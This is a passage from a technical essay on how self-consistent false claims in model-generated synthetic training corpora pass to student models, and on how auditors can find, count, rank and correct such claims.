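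Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter test model trained only on synthetic data. It beat an earlier Phi model on most reasoning tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. A model trained on equal shares of rewritten web pages and other synthetic text scored 7.7 points lower than the earlier model on TriviaQA. The developers also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more.

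Missing facts could explain much of this gap. In shorter runs, a mix of synthetic text and original web pages scored 10.6 points higher on TriviaQA than a mix of synthetic text and rewritten pages. The rewrites contained about 290 billion unique tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion for the web pages, so the rewrites probably covered fewer subjects.

The final Phi-4 model's score of 3.0 on SimpleQA is even less useful as a measure of inherited errors. Its developers trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered both its score and the number of false answers it gave.

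Phi-4's training mix shows how quickly exposure counts can grow. About 40% of its training tokens were synthetic, and training made 13.8 passes over the synthetic data. A false claim that occurred 22 times in that data would have had about 300 exposures. Over a run of roughly 10 trillion tokens, those exposures would have been about 33 billion tokens apart, which is close enough for gains to build up, according to the forgetting experiments by Chang and colleagues.

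Some of the quality checks would also have caught scattered errors better than consistent ones. For example, many questions the developers had collected lacked accurate answers, so they generated new answers and took a majority vote.

Students trained on text with a reliable source can be fairly accurate. *It's All Training* tested models on 500 subjects from SYNTH's Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the article. The articles supported 42% of the claims made by a SYNTH student with 600 million parameters, contradicted 11% and were inconclusive on the rest. Excluding the inconclusive claims, 79% were correct, compared with 66% for a Qwen3 model of the same size and 77% for Phi-4-mini, which is about six times as large.

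About a fifth of the SYNTH student's checkable claims were still wrong, but by Kalai and colleagues' argument, these errors didn't necessarily come from the corpus. On subjects outside the corpus, a larger SYNTH student declined to answer about 67% of the time. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the corpus.

Training on rewritten sources can teach a model many facts. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model turn Wikipedia articles into varied study material and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. Accuracy on questions about those articles rose from 7% to 66%, compared with 16% when the original articles were repeated and 26% when they were paraphrased. The synthetic text came to about 4 billion words for roughly 6,000 articles, so each fact may have appeared very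 many times.

The method has no separate fact-checking step, and the test doesn't show whether any of the remaining wrong answers came from the study material. Lin and colleagues found evidence that diluting text may not keep a model from learning it. They added other text to cut the study material's share of the training mix from 80% to 2.5%, but trained on the material itself for the same number of steps. With a higher learning rate and enough ordinary web text in the mix, the model recovered its original accuracy on the questions. Presumably, the model could also have learned a false claim in the study material despite the dilution.

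### The missing end-to-end experiment

No published experiment seems to have followed a teacher's own false claims into a student and measured how often the student adopts them after seeing them different numbers of times. The full chain from the teacher's error rate to the number of false claims the student learns therefore remains untested.

In the closest experiments, researchers chose the false claims and planted them in the training data. *Believe It or Not* varied the number of documents per false fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used documents about five false facts, including that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they in fact rejected. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text changed how strongly the models adopted the claims. But these experiments finetuned already-trained models, and they can't show how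 often a teacher would have repeated such claims without being told to.

A researcher could fill this gap by asking a teacher many thousands of obscure questions with known answers, using the same variety of prompts as a real corpus. If 5% of the questions produced self-consistent errors, 100,000 questions would yield 5,000 false claims. The researcher would randomly assign 1,000 of them to each of five exposure counts (1, 10, 100, 300 and 1,000). Random assignment matters because subjects that come up often in a real corpus differ in other ways from rare ones.

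The teacher would then write about 1.4 million passages that answer these questions, without seeing a source. At 100 tokens each, they would make up 0.14% of a 100-billion-token training run. Before training, the researcher would count how often each false claim actually appeared and search the rest of the data for true statements on the same questions.

The experiment also needs two comparison students. One would train on the same passages with the false claims corrected, to show whether correcting the corpus prevents the errors. The other would train without the passages, because a student can give the same wrong answer as its teacher without having learned it from the teacher. Suppose the student trained without the passages gives Russia as the birthplace of 40% of the Bulgarian chemists in the test, and a student with 300 false exposures per chemist does so for 70%. The false passages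 then account for 30 percentage points, and the other 40 would have occurred anyway.

The researcher would test all three students with newly worded open questions, both by sampling and by taking the most probable answer. The results for claims with one or ten exposures would be especially useful. Repeating the experiment with a much larger student would show whether it learns claims that a small one misses.

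## How to find repeated false claims in a real corpus

The usual way to check a synthetic corpus is to read a random sample of it. Suppose a corpus has 50 million documents, and 1,000 of them repeat the same false claim. The number of times an auditor can expect to come across it is:

expected sightings = sample size × documents with the claim / documents in the corpus

If a false claim appears in 1 of every 50,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents will contain 0.02 documents with the claim on average, so there is a 98% chance that the auditor never sees it. A sample of 500,000 will contain 10 on average.

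The small sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If 15% of documents contain an error, 1,000 documents give that figure to within about 2 percentage points. But they don't show which errors are repeated. If the corpus has 5,000 false claims that each appear in 1,000 documents, the sample contains about 100 instances of them, and only about one claim appears twice, so the rest look like one-off mistakes.

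An auditor can learn more from the same sample by searching the whole corpus for each false claim found in the sample. A claim that occurs 1,000 times is about 1,000 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that occurs once, so the search gives a reasonable estimate of how many false statements belong to repeated claims. But it finds only about 2% of the 5,000 claims, and a developer who wants to remove the rest still needs a list of them.

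### Extracting claims and merging paraphrases

To find repeated false claims, an auditor extracts claims from the documents, merges those that mean the same thing, counts and ranks them, and checks the top-ranked claims against outside sources.

A language model can do the extraction. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples. They prompted a model to extract up to ten claims per article, each naming its subject and stating a single fact, with no opinions or hedged statements. An audit for repetition would need a higher limit, because a list of ten could leave out a fact mentioned only in passing, such as UHU's home country in a chapter on adhesives.

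Extraction is probably the most expensive step. Saeed and Razniewski's reported costs suggest that their main model wrote articles for roughly $2 per million tokens. At that price, extraction would cost about $50,000 for Cosmopedia and $13 million for Trinity Large's 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text. The real cost may be lower, since input tokens usually cost less than output tokens. Another option is a very small model, such as the one with 0.5 billion parameters that *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses to extract a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence. That method keeps only the first such triple in each sentence, so it misses any other claims.

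The auditor can also extract claims from a random 1% of the corpus, which is the sample of 500,000 documents in the example. This works because the auditor is looking for claims that occur hundreds of times.

*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) describes a method for merging repeated claims, developed on tweets. A model turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a clustering program groups the closest ones. Claims about US elections formed 9,332 groups. The researchers first set aside every group with fewer than five tweets, which removed 89% of the groups. They then corrected the remaining 1,022 by hand to get 594 distinct claims.

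The right cutoff depends on the sample size. In a 1% sample, a cutoff of five keeps 97% of the claims that occur in 1,000 documents but only 18% of those that occur in 300. A cutoff of two keeps 80% of the claims that occur in 300 documents, but the list is much longer.

Contradictory claims can have similar embeddings. "UHU is a German company" and "UHU is a Dutch company" differ by one word, and a program that merges them hides the error. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed", merges two claims only if another model judges that each implies the other. Without this check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%.

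Matching claims by name can merge two subjects into one or count one subject as two. Saeed and Razniewski's program could merge the German city of Dresden with an American town of the same name. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, studied GPTKB, a database of 100 million statements that researchers drew from GPT-4.1, and found that at least 2% of its subjects were duplicates under another name. A false claim split between two names has a lower count under each, so it may miss the cutoff.

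### Counting a claim in the whole corpus

Once the sample turns up a suspicious claim, a search index can count it in the full corpus. The best-known tool is *Infini-gram* (2024). It sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase are next to one another in the index. Counting them takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of over a trillion tokens. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 175 gigabytes for Cosmopedia and 3.4 terabytes for FinePhrase.

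In a later version, *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, but queries take seconds instead of milliseconds. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Both tools have free public indexes of large web collections, but neither has one for Cosmopedia, Nemotron-CC or FinePhrase, so an auditor would have to index those first.

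These tools look for exact matches. As *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, a curly quotation mark or a different line break is enough to hide a copy, so a count is always a minimum. That minimum is acceptable for passages from published books, which websites tend to copy whole, but useless for a claim that a teacher has expressed in 400 different sentences.

A better query looks for the subject and the answer close together. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the two can be up to 100 tokens apart by default, and the limit can be raised to 1,000. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the count from a random subset and can wrongly return zero. *Counting Clues* (2025) adds that capital letters and leading spaces change the results, and that a query can combine at most four spellings of a term.

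A passage can name UHU and the Netherlands without calling the company Dutch, so the auditor has to read some of the matches. If the search finds 600 passages, and 40 out of 100 randomly chosen ones make the claim, the estimate is 240 false statements.

Searching by name also gets less reliable as the number of matches grows. Gottesman and colleagues compared it with an index built from their labeled mentions in Wikipedia. However many passages they retrieved from the labeled index, at least 97% were about the right subject. The figure fell to 84% for searches on a subject's full name and to 27% for searches that ignored capitals and included nicknames.

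Producing the labels takes a lot of compute, though. Labeling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 chips, or 960 chip-hours. At that rate, labeling FinePhrase would take about 130,000 chip-hours, nearly nine times as many as generating it took. Labeling only the passages found by a quick name search seems a reasonable compromise.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights parts of a trained model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. A developer could use it to investigate a false answer after training, but by then the student has already learned the claim.

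### Ranking the claims and checking the top of the list

The auditor doesn't yet know which claims are false, so the ranking should start with those that would do the most damage if they were. These are claims with a high exposure count, including repeated passes, that would also have a high false share if they turned out to be wrong.

To measure the competition, the auditor searches the human-written part of the training mix. If that part isn't searchable, the auditor can search public indexes instead. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists seven monthly copies of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, from January to July 2025.

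In the Petkov example, the 400 synthetic passages that name Russia far outnumber the 20 human-written statements of his true birthplace, so the claim belongs near the top of the list. If no human-written text links him to Russia, that also hints that the claim is false. *Beyond Math and Code* uses the same kind of evidence. It scores a model's sentences by how often their subject and object appear together in Wikipedia, but treats these co-occurrences as only a weak sign of truth.

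Looking for contradictions inside the synthetic corpus is less helpful. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) counts a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the collection contradicts it. This test would catch a teacher that gives Petkov five different birthplaces but miss one that always wrongly names Russia.

The final check, comparing each claim with outside sources, is the step where niche topics cause the most trouble. Saeed and Razniewski used a small language model to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, only 57% were about subjects with a Wikipedia page. Even for those, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unresolved. The unresolved share rose from 4% for subjects closely linked to the starting article to 43% for the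 most distant ones.

Any of the unresolved claims could be false, so the model's error rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to about 32%. That range is too wide to establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model rarely states falsehoods. They also conclude that claims go unresolved because the sources don't cover them. Searching trusted websites helped somewhat. Of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, 311 had usable evidence elsewhere, but 42% of the claims about them were still unresolved.

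The judge was also least reliable when it reported a contradiction. A human reviewer agreed with 27 of 33 such verdicts based on Wikipedia, so the correction for an imperfect fact-checker applies here too. If a claim appears hundreds of times and nobody can confirm it, deleting it is probably the best policy, because losing one obscure fact does the student very little harm.

### Questioning the teacher instead

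If the teacher writes from memory, a developer can look for repeated errors before generating the corpus. The developer asks the teacher questions about the topics on the prompt list many times, using the formats and temperature planned for the corpus, and sees which answers recur. For longer answers, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes how to split the text into single claims and group those with the same meaning.

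The share of responses that give a particular answer is an estimate of s. The developer can use it to predict the answer's exposure count, and needs to check only the answers with a high predicted count.

The cost depends on the number of questions rather than the number of tokens in the corpus. GPTKB's 100 million statements cost a little over $14,000, or about 0.014 cents each. At that price, asking a million questions 20 times each would cost about $2,800. Separate questions would probably cost more, because GPTKB collected many facts with each prompt.

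GPTKB also shows what such a search is likely to find. A model that checked samples of GPTKB's statements against web search results rated 75% as true. The share it rated false ranged from 17.5% for places to 27.3% for politics. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements that they couldn't verify as correct. In 32, the subject was real but the fact about it was wrong. One, for example, named William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio district. Errors like these are easy to turn into questions. Another nine came from mistakes in merging similar relations, so they aren't evidence of what the model GPTKB was extracted from knows.

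The developer has to question the teacher that wrote the corpus, and ask about the topics the corpus covers. Saeed and Razniewski had three models each write an encyclopedia, starting from the same article and choosing their own subjects. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three, so a list of one model's errors would be little help in predicting what another model will write. Questioning the teacher misses errors that come from misreading a source, and false claims that nobody thought to ask about.

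### Why agreement between answers is a poor filter

It would be much cheaper to flag suspicious answers automatically, without looking anything up. Many detectors try to do this by measuring how uncertain a model is. One of the best known, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and calculates:

H = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers are Russia and four are Bulgaria, H is 0.67. If all ten are Russia, H is 0, the same as if all ten were correct.

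Tan and colleagues tested this and other detectors on four models and two sets of questions. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Score on inconsistent errors | Score on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
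| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal signals | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's signals | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Of the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it mostly did worse than chance on self-consistent errors. This is because self-consistent errors never vary between samples and some correct answers do, which makes the correct answers look more suspicious.

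The probes are small classifiers trained to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activity as it processes them. The scores in the table come from probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to how a developer would use them. Adding a second model helped because the two models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. The second model only has to read the answer once. The best results came from using a large second model from a different family.

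Even a score of 0.85 isn't enough for automatic deletion. If 1% of statements are self-consistent errors, and a probe catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the rest, fewer than 5% of the flagged statements would be false. A probe like this is better for deciding which claims to check first.

Ganesh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the average scores that four detectors gave to different groups of answers, using three tests and 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and test, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. The pattern is clear, but the paper's description of the detectors as detecting consistency and not correctness is a little too strong given those six.

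Filters based on agreement also miss false claims that the teacher repeats consistently. Suppose a developer asks the teacher each question five times and keeps an answer only if at least four responses match. A false answer that the teacher gives 30% of the time passes about 3% of the time. One that it gives 90% of the time passes 92% of the time, and one that it always gives always passes. The filter lowers the error rate, perhaps by a lot, but the false claims with the highest exposure counts all remain.

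Taking a majority vote can make a false claim more frequent. If a teacher gives one false answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among 15 responses picks the false answer 79% of the time. Across 400 passages that each use such a vote, the false answer's exposure count rises from 240 to about 315.

### Remedies and what they change

The next table shows the effects of several remedies on the claim that Petkov was born in Russia, starting from the same 400 false statements and 20 true ones. The effects are invented.

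| Remedy | False statements | True statements | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| Give the teacher a correct source, which 95% of passages follow | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Have a second teacher, which knows the answer, write half the passages | 200 | 220 | 48% |
| Limit the topic to 100 passages | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Let the teacher decline, which it does half the time | 200 | 20 | 91% |
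| Add 400 true statements | 400 | 420 | 49% |
| Find and delete 80% of the false statements | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Find and correct 80% of the false statements | 80 | 340 | 19% |

Limits, refusals and deletion lower the exposure count but leave the false share high, because they add no true statements. They work only if the count falls below the number of exposures the student needs to learn the claim.

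**Supplying sources** changes both the error rate and s. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models relevant Wikipedia text, the models made fewer errors, and many of the remaining stable errors became unstable. The search program often retrieved different documents when the wording of a question changed. Ganesh and colleagues count this instability as a drawback because users get unpredictable answers. In a training corpus it is partly an advantage, because an unstable error has fewer exposures.

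The main drawback of rewriting is that it preserves errors in the source. Even staying close to a good source doesn't guarantee accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski compared their articles with those in Grokipedia, xAI's model-written encyclopedia, on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics. Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's as theirs was, yet Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims and 0.8% of theirs. This is only suggestive, because xAI hasn't disclosed how it produces the articles.

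**Using several teachers** lowers s and adds competing true statements. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred in another, so a second teacher will often get the answer right. But it also adds its own errors. If two teachers had equally many self-consistent errors and that much overlap, they would produce about 1.9 times as many distinct false claims as one teacher, each with about half the exposures. A false claim on a question with 1,000 passages would still have about 500 exposures. With three teachers, the true answer would usually have a clear majority.

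**Limiting rewrites per source** lowers n. No published experiment seems to have measured its effect on the false claims a student learns. The student needs repetition to learn true claims as much as false ones, so a strict limit would also keep it from learning correct facts about obscure subjects. A limit per source also does nothing about an error that 20 websites have copied from one another.

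**Letting the teacher decline** lowers the error rate on questions it can't answer. In one of Saeed and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5-mini listed the facts about a subject that it was at least 75% confident in before writing the article. The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, and the unresolved share fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, while the cost rose by about a third. Allowing more reasoning instead raised the contradicted share from 4.5% to 8.2%. Saeed and Razniewski think this happened because the model added more speculative details.

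However, a teacher is often confident in its self-consistent errors, so refusals will mostly remove the scattered ones. The low scores from asking a model whether its own answer is true are further evidence of this.

**Adding true text on topics with little coverage** increases the number of statements that compete with the false ones. It is the most direct protection for a niche topic, but also the hardest to provide, because people have written little about the topic. A developer could have a model rewrite one reliable biography of Petkov 400 times, but if the biography turns out to be wrong, the rewrites double the number of false statements.

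Once an audit has found a false claim, correcting the passages that repeat it is much better than deleting them, because no search finds every paraphrase. In the table, the search missed 80 false statements. These still outnumber the true statements four to one after deletion, but after correction the true statements outnumber them by more than four to one. Correction requires knowing the right answer, so deletion is the only choice for claims that nobody can verify.
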